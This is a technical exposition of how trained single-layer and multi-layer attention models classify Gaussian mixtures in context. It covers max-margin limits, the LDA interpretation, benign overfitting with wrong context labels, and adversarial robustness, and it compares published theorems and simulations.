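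$$(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0)^\top \hat\Lambda^{-1} x + \tfrac12\big(\hat\mu_0^\top\hat\Lambda^{-1}\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1^\top\hat\Lambda^{-1}\hat\mu_1\big) + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} > 0 ,$$

where the hats mark estimates and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the class frequencies. The layer has only some of these ingredients:

| Ingredient of LDA | Source in the trained layer |
|---|---|
| Difference of the class means | $2h$, computed from the prompt |
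| Inverse covariance | $W/2$, stored during pretraining |
| Shift for means of unequal length | missing |
| Shift for unequal class frequencies | missing |

If the context has equally many examples of each class and both shifts are known to be zero, the layer with $W = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ makes the same decisions as LDA with the exact covariance. But it is a specialised version of LDA, because it learns only one vector, $h$, from the prompt, and the rest of the rule is fixed beforehand.

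### Finitely many tasks: the weights grow and only their direction settles

With a finite number of tasks, there may be no $W$ that minimizes the loss. If some $W$ classifies every pretraining query correctly, then $2W$ does too, with larger scores and a smaller loss. Scaling $W$ up further always lowers the loss again, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights.

The training loss has a finite minimiser only if there are enough tasks. Each task contributes one training point, the $d\times d$ matrix $hx^\top$ with the query's label, so the layer is a linear classifier in about $d^2$ dimensions. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the threshold for a closely related problem, with standard Gaussian inputs and labels drawn from a logistic model. If the labels carried no signal, a finite minimiser would exist only above about $2d^2$ tasks, or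 20,000 tasks when $d=100$. A stronger signal or longer prompts raise the threshold, because they make the tasks easier to separate.

The same counting should roughly hold for Gaussian mixtures. But if the training signal is very strong, for example $R = 50$ in 100 dimensions, even plain averaging would almost never misclassify a pretraining query, so the weights grow for any realistic number of tasks.

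Frei and Vardi analyse this case. By a theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the direction of $W$ still converges when the step size is small enough. Its limit is the max-margin solution, the matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm among all those that satisfy

$$y_\tau\, h_\tau^\top W x_\tau \ge 1 \qquad \text{for every pretraining task } \tau = 1, \dots, B ,$$

where $h_\tau$ is the signed average of task $\tau$ and $(x_\tau, y_\tau)$ its query. The sign of $\hat y$ depends only on the direction of $W$, so the max-margin solution determines all predictions in the limit.

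For $\Lambda = I$, the theorem has three conditions:

- The training signal $R$ must be well above $\sqrt d$.
- The number of tasks $B$ should be at least of order $d$. Fewer are allowed, but the guarantee gets weaker as $B/d$ falls.
- The dimension must be large compared with the number of tasks on a logarithmic scale, $d \ge C\log^4(2B^2/\delta)$, where $C$ is a constant above 1 and $\delta$ sets the probability that the pretraining data are unusually bad.

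The training prompts can be as short as a single example, because at this signal strength one example nearly reveals $\mu$. With correct context labels, the error on a new task is then at most

$$2e^{-c\rho\sqrt d} + 4e^{-c\rho\tilde R} + 2e^{-c\rho\sqrt{M}\tilde R^2/\sqrt d}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\min(B/d,\,1)}{\log^2(2B^2/\delta)},$$

for some constant $c$. (The theorem also allows wrong labels in the test context.)

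The test signal $\tilde R$ can be much weaker than the training signal. Up to logarithmic factors, $\tilde R$ can be of order 1 if the prompt is long enough, and a single example is enough once $\tilde R$ reaches about $d^{1/4}$. The layer can therefore be trained on tasks with hardly any uncertainty and then solve tasks that require combining many weak examples.

The proof shows why this works. Write the signed average as $\mu + z/\sqrt M$ and the query times its label as $\mu + z'$, with independent standard Gaussian noise $z$ and $z'$. The prediction is correct if

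$$\mu^\top W\mu + \mu^\top W z' + \frac{z^\top W\mu}{\sqrt M} + \frac{z^\top W z'}{\sqrt M} > 0 .$$

Averaged over the direction of $\mu$, the first term is $\tilde R^2\,\mathrm{tr}(W)/d$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(W)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The Frobenius norm $\lVert W\rVert_F$ limits the other terms. So it is enough to show that $W$ has a large trace and a small norm, and Frei and Vardi find $\mathrm{tr}(W) \approx d/R^2$ and $\lVert W\rVert_F \approx \sqrt d/R^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound on the norm holds because the identity matrix divided by about $R^2$ satisfies all the constraints, and the max-margin solution can't have a larger norm.

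Inserting these values gives a signal of $\tilde R^2/R^2$ and noise terms of about $\tilde R/R^2$ and $\sqrt{d/M}/R^2$. The training signal $R$ cancels in the signal-to-noise ratio, so accuracy depends on how $\tilde R^2$ compares with $\tilde R$ and $\sqrt{d/M}$, as it does for plain averaging.

A matrix whose trace is exactly $\sqrt d$ times its Frobenius norm must be a multiple of the identity. The theorem establishes this ratio only up to logarithmic factors, so $W$ resembles a multiple of the identity but need not be one.

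This differs from the inverse covariance of Shen and colleagues. For a general $\Lambda$, Frei and Vardi's bound depends on the variance in the noisiest direction, much as a bound for plain averaging would, and shows no benefit from rescaling. This is expected because plain averaging already classifies the pretraining queries correctly under their conditions, so the training data do little to push $W$ towards $\Lambda^{-1}$. The LDA reading has therefore been proved for unlimited tasks with overlapping classes, but not for a limited number of very easy tasks.

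The theorem also requires very high dimensions. With $B = d$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the third condition requires more than 1.2 million dimensions even if $C$ is as small as 1. The evidence at ordinary sizes comes from simulations in which Frei and Vardi trained for 300 steps. Test accuracy improved as the number of tasks approached the dimension, and a larger $\tilde R$ reduced the number of tasks needed.

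For large enough $\tilde R$ and $M$, the theorem holds with as few as about $\sqrt d$ training tasks, which seems surprisingly few for learning $d^2$ weights. Suppose there are only 25 training tasks in 100 dimensions, and $W$ is the projection onto the space spanned by their 25 means. The projection removes about three quarters of a new mean's squared length, but it also removes the noise in 75 of the 100 dimensions. With 40 context examples, the accuracy would be about 96% at $\tilde R = 4$ and 78% at $\tilde R = 2$, compared with over 99.9% and 94% for $W = I$. A few tasks are therefore enough when the test signal is strong, but classifying well with a weak signal requires a $W$ that covers all directions.

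Errors from few tasks and from short prompts can occur together. For their logistic problem, Rysmakhanov and colleagues let $N$ grow in proportion to $d$ and $B$ in proportion to $d^2$, and split the score of a test query into three parts: a rescaled version of the true signal, noise from the test context, and noise that arises because the learned matrix is not an exact multiple of the identity. A longer test prompt removes only the noise from the context. The derivation relies on unproved assumptions, but its predictions matched simulations in 32 and 64 dimensions.

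### A shared subspace reduces the number of examples

On the tasks so far with $\Lambda = I$, pretraining cannot beat plain averaging. It can on Magen and Vardi's tasks, whose means all lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. Let $P$ be a $d\times k$ matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, so that $PP^\top$ projects onto it. $W$ is again the max-margin solution. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the requirements compare as follows:

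| Requirement | Frei and Vardi, $\Lambda = I$ | Magen and Vardi |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal $R$ | well above $\sqrt d$ | between 1 and $\sqrt d$ |
| Pretraining tasks $B$ for the full guarantee | $d$ | $dk/R^2$ |
| Examples per pretraining task $N$ | 1 | $d/R^2$ |
| Examples at test $M$ | $d/\tilde R^4$ | $k/\tilde R^4$ |

With high probability over the pretraining data, the error on a new task is at most

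$$6\exp\!\left(-\frac{c}{\log^2(B/\delta)}\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\sqrt{\tfrac{BR^2}{dk}}\Big)\cdot\min\!\Big(\sqrt k,\;\tilde R,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{M\tilde R^4}{k}}\Big)\right).$$

The context length $M$ appears only in $M\tilde R^4/k$, so about $k/\tilde R^4$ examples are enough. Giraud and Verzelen's lower bound implies that any learner that has only the prompt needs about $d/\tilde R^4$ examples.

Magen and Vardi also show that a learner that is told the subspace still needs about $k/\tilde R^4$ examples. Otherwise it could solve ordinary $k$-dimensional tasks with fewer examples than they require, by placing them in a larger space and adding noise in the extra directions. The trained layer is therefore close to the best possible, but for a very small error $\varepsilon$ its guarantee requires examples in proportion to $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the lower bound.

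The proof is similar to the earlier one. The projection $PP^\top$, divided by about $R^2$, satisfies the margin constraints, so the norm of $W$ is at most about $\sqrt k/R^2$, compared with $\sqrt d/R^2$ in Frei and Vardi. The part of $W$ inside the subspace has a trace of at least about $k/R^2$. The signal stays the same size, and the noise from estimating $\mu$ falls from $\sqrt{d/M}$ to $\sqrt{k/M}$.

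The subspace enters the weights at the first step of training. Starting from $W = 0$, this gradient descent step sets $W$ to a multiple of the average of $y_\tau h_\tau x_\tau^\top$ over the pretraining tasks. The noise in the context and the noise in the query are independent, so the expected value of this average is $\mathbb{E}[\mu\mu^\top] = (R^2/k)\,PP^\top$. Each task gives one noisy direction in the subspace, and the average over many tasks covers the whole subspace.

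Magen and Vardi leave open whether the layer performs exactly this procedure, projecting and then averaging, as the number of tasks goes to infinity. A symmetry argument settles this for the loss averaged over unlimited tasks. Rotating the inputs within the subspace, or within the space perpendicular to it, doesn't change the distribution of tasks, so the unique minimiser must have the form $a\,PP^\top + b\,(I - PP^\top)$. Outside the subspace, $h$ contains only noise, and reversing the sign of that noise changes $b$ to $-b$ without affecting the average loss. Because the minimiser is unique, $b$ must be zero.

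In the earlier example with $d = 100$, $k = 10$, $R = 2$ and $M = 10$, the exact projection reduces the term $d/M = 10$ in the accuracy formula to $k/M = 1$, which raises the accuracy from $\Phi(1.05) \approx 0.85$ to $\Phi(1.72) \approx 0.96$. Plain averaging would need about 74 examples to reach the same accuracy. The remaining 4% error rate is mostly due to the overlap between the classes, which causes a 2% error rate even when $\mu$ is known.

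Magen and Vardi tested the result with $d = 500$, $k = 30$ and $B = 20{,}000$. They trained the layer on prompts of 40 examples for 200 to 300 steps and measured its accuracy on 1,200 new tasks. The layer was more accurate than plain averaging and than a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) trained on the context alone. It was nearly as accurate as averaging after projection onto the true subspace. At these sizes, with ten examples and $\tilde R = 2$, the accuracy formula gives 71% for plain averaging and 93% with the exact projection.

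The theorem doesn't cover this experiment. For 20,000 tasks, no value of $R$ satisfies both the theorem's upper and lower limits unless $d$ is above about 970, even with the most favourable constants. The training was also far too short to assume that $W$ had reached its limiting direction. The layer evidently finds the subspace under much milder conditions than the proof requires.

Magen and Vardi describe the required amount of pretraining as independent of the dimension $d$, which is true if $R/\sqrt d$ stays fixed, so that the class means move further apart as $d$ grows. If $R$ is fixed instead, the required number of pretraining tasks and the length of their prompts both grow in proportion to $d$. Only the required length of the test prompt is independent of $d$ in both cases.

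### Where the rule fails

The theorems assume test tasks that resemble the pretraining tasks in three respects: the classes are equally common, the means have equal length as measured with $\Lambda^{-1}$, and the noise covariance is still $\Lambda$. Shen and colleagues work out what happens otherwise. Let the class frequencies be $p_1$ and $p_0$ and the test covariance $\Gamma$, and let both prompt lengths go to infinity. The layer's score converges to

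$$2\,(p_1\mu_1 - p_0\mu_0)^\top\Lambda^{-1}x ,$$

whereas the true log-odds are

$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Gamma^{-1}x + \tfrac12\big(\mu_0^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mu_0 - \mu_1^\top\Gamma^{-1}\mu_1\big) + \log\frac{p_1}{p_0} .$$

More context examples cannot close any gap between these two expressions, since both already assume unlimited context.

**Unequal class frequencies.** In a one-dimensional task with means $+1$ and $-1$, unit variance and 80% positive labels, the signed average converges to $0.8\cdot 1 - 0.2\cdot(-1) = 1$, the same value as with balanced classes, so the layer's score is $2x$ and its boundary is at 0. The true log-odds are $2x + \log 4$, so the best boundary is at $-\tfrac12\log 4 \approx -0.69$. For $x$ between $-0.69$ and 0, the layer predicts the negative class although the positive class is more likely.

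About 13% of queries fall into this interval. The layer gets 84% of all queries right, compared with 89% for the best rule. The gap is modest here, but it grows as the labels become more imbalanced. If 99% of the labels are positive, the layer still gets 84% right, while always answering "positive" would get 99% right.

The labels in the prompt show how common each class is, but the layer can't add a shift to its score, because every term in the score is multiplied by $x$. One remedy would be to append a constant 1 to every input. The signed average would then include the average label, which is 0.6 in the example with 80% positive labels, and $W$ could scale it and add it to the score. A factor of 2 would give a shift of 1.2, close to the correct $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The layer would have to learn this factor from pretraining tasks with unequal class frequencies, because the shift is of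 little use on balanced tasks. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) examines whether a single softmax head can represent and learn LDA's rule when the class frequencies differ.

If the means aren't opposite, an imbalance also changes the direction of the signed average, so the boundary is tilted as well as misplaced.

**Means of unequal length.** In the earlier example, the classes are centred at 1 and 3. The rule $h^\top W x$ changes sign at $x = 0$ for every $W$, so training cannot move its boundary to 2. With balanced classes, subtracting the average input $\bar x$ from every point would fix the problem by making the means $-1$ and $1$. But the correction $h^\top W\bar x$ is a product of two averages over the context, and a single layer of linear attention doesn't compute such products.

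Shen and colleagues trained networks on three-class tasks whose means had very different lengths, then tested them on tasks that met all the assumptions. The single linear layer did considerably worse than it did after training on means of equal length. The performance of a three-layer softmax transformer dropped less.

**A changed covariance.** Suppose that in the two-dimensional example with $\mu = (1, 1)$ and noise variances of 0.25 and 4, the variances swap places at test time. The problem is as easy as before, but the layer now puts 16 times the weight on the noisier coordinate, and its accuracy with unlimited context drops from 98% to

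$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4 + 0.25}{\sqrt{4^2\cdot 4 + 0.25^2\cdot 0.25}}\right) = \Phi(0.53) \approx 0.70 .$$

Plain averaging, which ignores the covariance, stays at 83%. What the layer learned in pretraining has become a handicap.

A change of scale affects the layer less. If all variances become four times as large, the best direction and the layer's decisions stay the same, but its predicted probabilities are too extreme. For example, it predicts 88% where the correct probability is 62%.

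Training on several covariances doesn't solve the problem for a single layer, because its one $W$ has to be a compromise between them. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a layer trained on tasks with four different covariance matrices did worse on tasks with one of those matrices than a layer trained on that matrix alone. The three-layer transformer again did better. Depth helps because later layers can use inputs that earlier layers have transformed. For covariances that rotate from task to task, Kumano's construction needs one layer for each distinct noise variance among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component. With this construction, a single layer is enough only when the noise variance is the same in all those directions.

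## Wrong labels in the context: proof and simulation

A prompt can also contain wrong labels. For example, someone who labels twenty film reviews by hand may get four wrong. Frei and Vardi model this by flipping each context label at test time with probability $p < 1/2$. They pretrain the layer only on tasks with correct labels.

They say that a trained model exhibits benign overfitting in context if two things hold:

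- **Memorisation.** With high probability, every context example gets its given label when it returns as the query: $\text{sign}(\hat y(x_k)) = y_k$ for all $k \le M$, including the examples whose labels are wrong.
- **Generalisation.** On new items from the same task, the error is at most $p + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ vanishes as the problem grows.

The error on new items can't go below $p$ because, under this definition, the query's label is also flipped with probability $p$. The error against the true classes is close to zero. With $p = 0.2$, the same classifier can have an accuracy of about 0.8 or about 1.0, depending on which labels the experimenter counts as correct.

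Frei and Vardi illustrate the idea with a prompt that gives Paris for France, Glasgow for the UK and DC for the USA. In their sketch, which is not an experiment, the model repeats Glasgow when the UK comes up again but correctly answers Ottawa for Canada. Unlike in the Gaussian tasks, the answer for Canada would have to come from the model's weights, because no list of other capitals can teach it.

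The term "benign overfitting" comes from ordinary supervised learning, where the wrong labels end up in the weights. In in-context learning, the weights stay fixed and the wrong labels disappear with the prompt. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, prove a supervised result of this kind for a small softmax attention model whose inputs contain one token with the class signal and several tokens of pure noise. After two steps of gradient descent, the model fits every training label by attending mostly to the noise tokens in the mislabelled examples. If the signal is too weak, the max-margin solution still fits the training labels but generalises poorly. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) similarly distinguishes benign from harmful overfitting for a two-layer transformer. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* uses nearly the same name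 for a different effect, in which larger models memorise their pretraining tasks and also get better at new ones.

### How an average can remember a wrong label

The simplest case is plain averaging, $W = I$. Multiplying the layer's score for context example $k$ by $M$ and by the given label $y_k$ gives

$$M\,y_k\,h^\top x_k = \lVert x_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq k} (y_i x_i)^\top (y_k x_k).$$

The layer reproduces the label if this number is positive. The first term is always positive, because the average $h$ contains the example itself. The sum measures how well the other examples agree with the label.

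Take $d = 1000$, $M = 20$, $\tilde R = 6$ and four flipped labels. An example with a correct label contributes $+\mu$ plus noise to the signed sum, and a flipped one contributes $-\mu$ plus noise. For one of the flipped examples:

- Its squared length is about $\tilde R^2 + d = 36 + 1000 = 1036$.
- Of the other 19 examples, 16 have correct labels and three do not, so together they contribute $13\mu$. The inner product with $-\mu$ is $-13 \cdot 36 = -468$.

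The total is 568, with a standard deviation of about 161. The layer therefore reproduces each flipped label with a probability of about 0.9998.

For a new item, there is no first term. The 20 examples together contribute $12\mu$, so the score in favour of the true class is $12 \cdot 36 = 432$, again with a standard deviation of about 161. The accuracy is $\Phi(2.68) \approx 0.996$. Without flipped labels it would be 0.9999, so the four flipped labels lower accuracy by only about 0.004.

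Nearly all of the 1036 comes from the example's own noise, which in 1,000 dimensions is unlike any other example's. Even a query that isn't an exact copy of the flipped example usually gets the wrong label if it has the same true class and its noise has a correlation of more than about 0.43 with that example's noise.

The overfitting is not benign for the flipped item itself. Without that item in the context, the layer would use the other 19 examples to give its true class with a probability of about 0.998. It gives the wrong answer only because the context includes the item with its flipped label.

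With $F$ flipped labels, the mean score for a flipped example simplifies to

$$d - (M - 2F)\,\tilde R^2 .$$

Raising the signal strength therefore ends the memorisation. In the example the score reaches zero at $\tilde R = \sqrt{1000/12} \approx 9.1$:

| Test signal $\tilde R$ | Flipped labels reproduced | Accuracy on new items (true classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.77 |
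| 4 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 99.98% | 0.996 |
| 8 | 91% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 14% | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.02% | 1.00 |

The formula also implies that each flipped label is easier to memorise when there are more of them, because the flipped examples partly cancel the effect of the correct ones.

### The theorem

Frei and Vardi prove that this also happens when $W$ is the max-margin solution that pretraining approaches, which need not be an exact multiple of the identity. Their second theorem has the same conditions on pretraining as their result for $\Lambda = I$ above, and $p$ must stay a fixed distance below one half. With $\rho$ defined as before, the probability that the layer fails to reproduce at least one context label is at most

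$$4M e^{-u} + 8M e^{-v}, \qquad u = c\rho\sqrt{d/M}, \quad v = \frac{c\rho\, d}{M\max(\tilde R, \tilde R^2)} .$$

The error on a new item is at most $p + 2e^{-cM}$ plus the earlier bound for correct labels.

The proof compares the same terms as the worked example. The similarity of example $k$ to itself is now $x_k^\top W x_k$, which is about the trace of $W$. The contribution of the other examples is at most about $M\tilde R^2/d$ times the trace, and the noise is about $\sqrt M$ times the Frobenius norm of $W$. Since the trace is about $\sqrt d$ times this norm, up to logarithmic factors, memorisation requires $d$ to be large compared with both $M\tilde R^2$ and $M$.

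Generalisation requires $\tilde R$ to be well above both 1 and $(d/M)^{1/4}$. The term $e^{-cM}$ covers cases where label noise happens to flip about half the labels or more, so that the context indicates no class or the wrong one. With 20 examples and $p = 0.2$, the probability of this is about 0.3%.

Up to constants and logarithms, benign overfitting thus occurs for

$$(d/M)^{1/4} \ll \tilde R \ll (d/M)^{1/2} .$$

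For $d = 1000$ and $M = 20$, the two limits are 2.7 and 7.1, which agrees with the table. The range between them shrinks as the context gets longer. With 200 examples, 20% flipped, the limits are 1.5 and 2.2. At $\tilde R = 2.2$, plain averaging reproduces only about 79% of the flipped labels and classifies only 87% of new items correctly. Frei and Vardi's example fixes $M$ at a large constant and sets $\tilde R = d^\beta$ with $\beta$ between $1/4$ and $1/2$, so the range widens as $d$ grows.

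The bounds are uninformative for problems of ordinary size. With 20 examples, $B = d$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, the bound on the probability of failed memorisation stays above 1 until $d$ exceeds two billion. The theorem proves that the effect exists in the limit, but evidence about realistic dimensions has to come from simulations and from calculations like the one above.

### Simulations after finite training

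Frei and Vardi trained the layer for only 300 steps, on their usual easy tasks with correct labels, and then tested it on 2,500 tasks with flipped context labels. They measured how often the layer gave context examples their given labels and how accurately it classified new items. When $\tilde R$ was small and $d$ was large compared with $M$, the layer reproduced the context labels but classified new items poorly. At intermediate $\tilde R$, it reproduced the context labels and also classified new items well. At very large $\tilde R$, its accuracy on new items was optimal and it no longer reproduced the wrong labels. The same three stages appear in the table for plain averaging, so the effect doesn't require training $W$ all the way to its limiting direction.

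Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) trained the same one-matrix layer in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, a student project at UC San Diego, but they flipped labels during pretraining as well and used the same signal strength $R$ in training and evaluation. Each run lasted at most 1,000 steps, with a new batch of tasks at every step. Their "in-context accuracy" is the share of context examples classified correctly, and their "validation accuracy" is the accuracy on queries from new tasks.

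The table compares four of their runs with what plain averaging would give. Each run used 20 context examples and 20% noise. The calculated values allow for the fact that the number of flipped labels varies from prompt to prompt.

| $d$ | $R$ | Labels flipped | In-context accuracy: reported | In-context accuracy: averaging | Validation accuracy: reported | Validation accuracy: averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
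| 1500 | 8.97 | context and query | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1500 | 1.35 | context and query | 0.75 | 1.00 | about 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1000 | 6.45 | context only | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 6.71 | context only | 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The run with $d = 1500$ and $R = 8.97$ is a convincing case of benign overfitting. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and the layer misses only 1% of all labels, it must reproduce at least 95% of the wrong ones. A validation accuracy of 0.8 is the highest possible when a fifth of the query labels are flipped. Benign overfitting also occurred here with the training signal $R$ far below $\sqrt d \approx 39$, which the theorem requires it to exceed.

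With $R = 1.35$, the classes overlap so much that even plain averaging would reach an accuracy of only 0.53 on new queries. The in-context accuracy of 0.75 is more informative, because plain averaging would reproduce practically every label in the context. The trained $W$ must therefore have been far from a multiple of the identity. This is plausible, because each training task adds to $W$ a signal proportional to $R^2$ and much more noise. A rough calculation that treats $W$ as an average over the 1.5 million tasks of a full run gives an in-context accuracy of 0.70.

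Imperfect weights also explain part of what Chandrupatla and colleagues observed with 30% noise on both context and query labels, which limits accuracy to 0.70. Validation accuracy was 0.68 at $d = 500$ with $R = 6.45$, the same as averaging gives, but only 0.63 at $d = 1000$ with $R = 7.94$ and at $d = 1500$ with $R = 8.97$. Averaging would still reach 0.68 in the last two cases, so the higher dimension, to which they attribute the drop, mainly made $W$ harder to learn rather than the tasks harder to solve.

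### The doubtful result at 500 dimensions

The in-context accuracy reported in the last row of the table doesn't fit the averaging rule. With four flipped labels, the mean score of a flipped example is $500 - 12 \cdot 45 = -40$, so the other examples usually outweigh its label. On average over the random number of flips, the layer should reproduce only about 56% of the wrong labels, which gives an in-context accuracy of 0.91.

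The difference is too large to be due to chance. Chandrupatla and colleagues explain on their project page that "reaches 1.0" means an average of at least 0.99 over three random seeds. The layer would have to reproduce at least 95% of the flipped labels to reach that level. Training is also unlikely to explain the difference, because when noise is equal in all directions, training pushes $W$ towards a multiple of the identity, which makes the same decisions as plain averaging.

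The runs may have used correct context labels for evaluation. With no flipped labels, averaging gives an accuracy of 1.0 on both measures at $d = 500$. The reported training accuracies, however, are consistent with prompts that contain flipped labels. For $d = 100$ and $R = 3$, training accuracy stayed at about 0.95, and averaging with 20% flipped labels gives 0.95. For $d = 500$ and 40% noise, training accuracy stayed at about 0.8, and averaging gives 0.79.

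Every step uses new tasks, so training and validation accuracy should agree if their prompts are generated the same way. But the paper says that the noise hurts training accuracy most, so the validation prompts may be generated differently. Against this explanation, the project page states that in-context accuracy refers to the noisy labels and gives a validation accuracy of about 0.8 for the run with 40% noise.

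Separate accuracies for the flipped and unflipped examples would show whether the layer memorised the wrong labels. Without them, the run at 500 dimensions is poor evidence that it did. The run also gives little support to the project's broader conclusion that benign overfitting is the default when only context labels are noisy. The result at $d = 1000$ is more plausible, because averaging would reproduce over 99% of the flipped labels there.

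### What noise during pretraining would change

Frei and Vardi leave open the case of pretraining with wrong labels, and they expect the theory to look quite different. Their proof describes a matrix $W$ whose prediction matches the given label for every pretraining query. If some of those labels are wrong, such a matrix may not exist, and any that does has memorised the wrong labels in its weights. They consider it unclear whether it could still generalise.

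The closest later theory, by Rysmakhanov and colleagues, uses a logistic model in which both context and query labels are random. The resulting label errors occur mostly near the class boundary, whereas flips affect all items equally. In simulations with 64 dimensions, the error rose sharply near the predicted threshold for a finite minimiser, somewhat above $2d^2$ tasks. The squared distance between $W$ and a multiple of the identity fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tasks. The predicted probabilities improved less steadily, and at some prompt lengths, more tasks turned an underconfident model into an overconfident one.

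For the Gaussian-mixture layer with unlimited tasks and $\Lambda = I$, randomly flipping labels favours no direction, so the best $W$ is still a positive multiple of the identity. Label noise in pretraining changes only that multiple, which affects the layer's confidence but not its decisions. The layer therefore reproduces the same wrong labels, however many labels are flipped in pretraining.

Chandrupatla and colleagues' runs suggest that pretraining noise can be harmless well before this limit. At $d = 1500$, a full run covers at most 1.5 million tasks, well below $2d^2 = 4.5$ million, so a matrix that fits every wrong query label very probably exists. But the layer was trained on each task only once, and training stopped long before it could find that matrix.

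More flexible models can change their rule in response to noise. In linear regression without noise, the best rule fits all context examples exactly. Li and colleagues found that a transformer trained on such tasks was very sensitive to small changes in the prompt, especially when the number of examples was close to the dimension. Training with noisy labels made it more stable. Their explanation is that the best rule for noisy labels is a form of ridge regression, which doesn't reproduce every context label.

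Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, retrained attention-only softmax transformers on classification tasks with noisy labels. The networks learned the same weight structure and layer-by-layer procedure as those trained on correct labels, with parameter values adjusted to the task. Each layer updates both the positions and the stored labels of the context examples, so similar examples can dilute a wrong label before it reaches the query. This can't happen in a single linear layer, which has no earlier step in which to update the labels.

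## What changes with softmax attention and more layers

A single linear layer learns one vector from the prompt, the signed average $h$, and takes everything else from its weights. A second layer can learn more because it works on tokens that the first layer has already changed. Softmax attention can also give most of the weight to a few context examples. The proofs mainly show what such networks can represent and, in some cases, what training finds. Experiments on small transformers are the main evidence about which procedure a trained network uses.

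### Two layers can infer the noise from the prompt

A single linear attention layer can only average the labeled examples on Kumano's tasks, where the noise covariance rotates from task to task. In the two-dimensional example with $\mu = (1,1)$ and noise variances of 0.25 and 4, its accuracy is 83%, while the best possible is 98%.

The missing information is in the matrix $S = \frac1M\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which records how widely the inputs spread in each direction. In Kumano's construction, the layers leave the inputs alone and change only the label entries. A layer of strength $\xi$ computes the label-weighted average of the context inputs, takes its inner product with each token's input, and adds $\xi$ times the result to that token's label entry. After the first layer, the label entry of example $i$ is $y_i + \xi_1 h^\top x_i$. The second layer averages with these new labels:

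$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M (y_i + \xi_1 h^\top x_i)\,x_i = h + \xi_1 S h .$$

The query's label entry, which started at zero, ends up as

$$\big[(\xi_1+\xi_2)\,h + \xi_1\xi_2\, S h\big]^\top x .$$

With unlimited context, and with coordinates along the task's own axes, $h = (1,1)$ and $S$ is the noise covariance plus $\mu\mu^\top$. This gives $Sh = (2.25, 6)$, whose second entry is larger because the second axis is noisier. Subtracting it from a multiple of $h$ leaves

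$$6.25\,h - S h = (4,\ 0.25),$$

which is exactly the best direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The strengths $\xi_1 = 0.48$ and $\xi_2 = -0.12$ produce a positive multiple of it. When the axes turn, $h$ and $Sh$ turn with them, so the same two strengths reach 98% in every task.

If all relevant variances were equal, $Sh$ would be parallel to $h$ and a second layer would add nothing. With three different variances, the construction also needs $S^2h$ and therefore a third layer. In general, let $r$ be the number of distinct eigenvalues of the covariance (the variances along its principal axes), counting only axes along which $\mu$ has a nonzero component. Kumano proves that $r$ layers are enough to bring the error within order $1/N$ of the optimum, where $N$ is the number of context examples. If training finds the global minimum of the loss on $B$ tasks, the resulting weights achieve this up to a further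 error of order $1/\sqrt B$. For gradient-based training, Kumano has a proof only for two layers and $r \le 2$, with all weights fixed except the last key-query matrix.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Kumano's simulation with 100 dimensions and $r = 10$, a network with only two layers was nearly optimal.

### Robustness depends on the pretraining loss

Kumano mainly studies queries that an adversary has shifted by a limited distance to cause a mistake. For these queries, the best rule uses the direction $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $\tau$ grows with the distance allowed. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau = 1$ when the adversary can move each query by up to 0.82. The best weights are then 4 to 1, because a rule that relies almost entirely on one axis is easy to attack along that axis.

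| Weights on the two axes | Accuracy on clean queries | Accuracy on shifted queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 (best for clean queries) | 98% | 68% |
| 4 to 1 (best for shifted queries) | 96% | 71% |

Two layers can represent either rule, since $7.25\,h - Sh$ has the ratio 4 to 1. Standard pretraining produces the first. Kumano proves that standard pretraining fails to reach the best robust error whenever the adversary has any power and $r \ge 2$, even with unlimited tasks and context. Adversarial pretraining, which computes the loss after the worst allowed shift of each query, reaches the best robust error on new tasks and doesn't require perturbing the context examples.

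This robustness reduces clean accuracy somewhat, even with unlimited data, as in the table. Under certain conditions it also requires more context examples. Getting within a fixed margin of the best error takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples for shifted queries, compared with one for clean queries.

Kumano also trained six-layer softmax transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on new image classes. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The theorem does not cover softmax attention or images, but the effects go in the direction it predicts.

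### When softmax attention behaves like linear attention

Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{u^\top x}$ and normalizing gives the same Gaussian with its mean shifted by $\Gamma u$, where $\Gamma$ is its covariance. Softmax attention reweights the tokens in a prompt in the same way, with $u$ linear in the query. If the tokens come from one Gaussian centred at zero and the prompt is infinitely long, the output is therefore also linear in the query.

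*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) extends this to finite prompts by proving that a softmax layer's output and gradients approach their infinite-prompt limits as the prompt grows. For in-context linear regression, this means that training the softmax layer on long enough prompts brings its error as close as desired to the optimum. The theorem doesn't specify how long the prompts must be. In the paper's simulations with five-dimensional inputs, linear attention had lower error at every prompt length, although the gap narrowed as prompts got longer.

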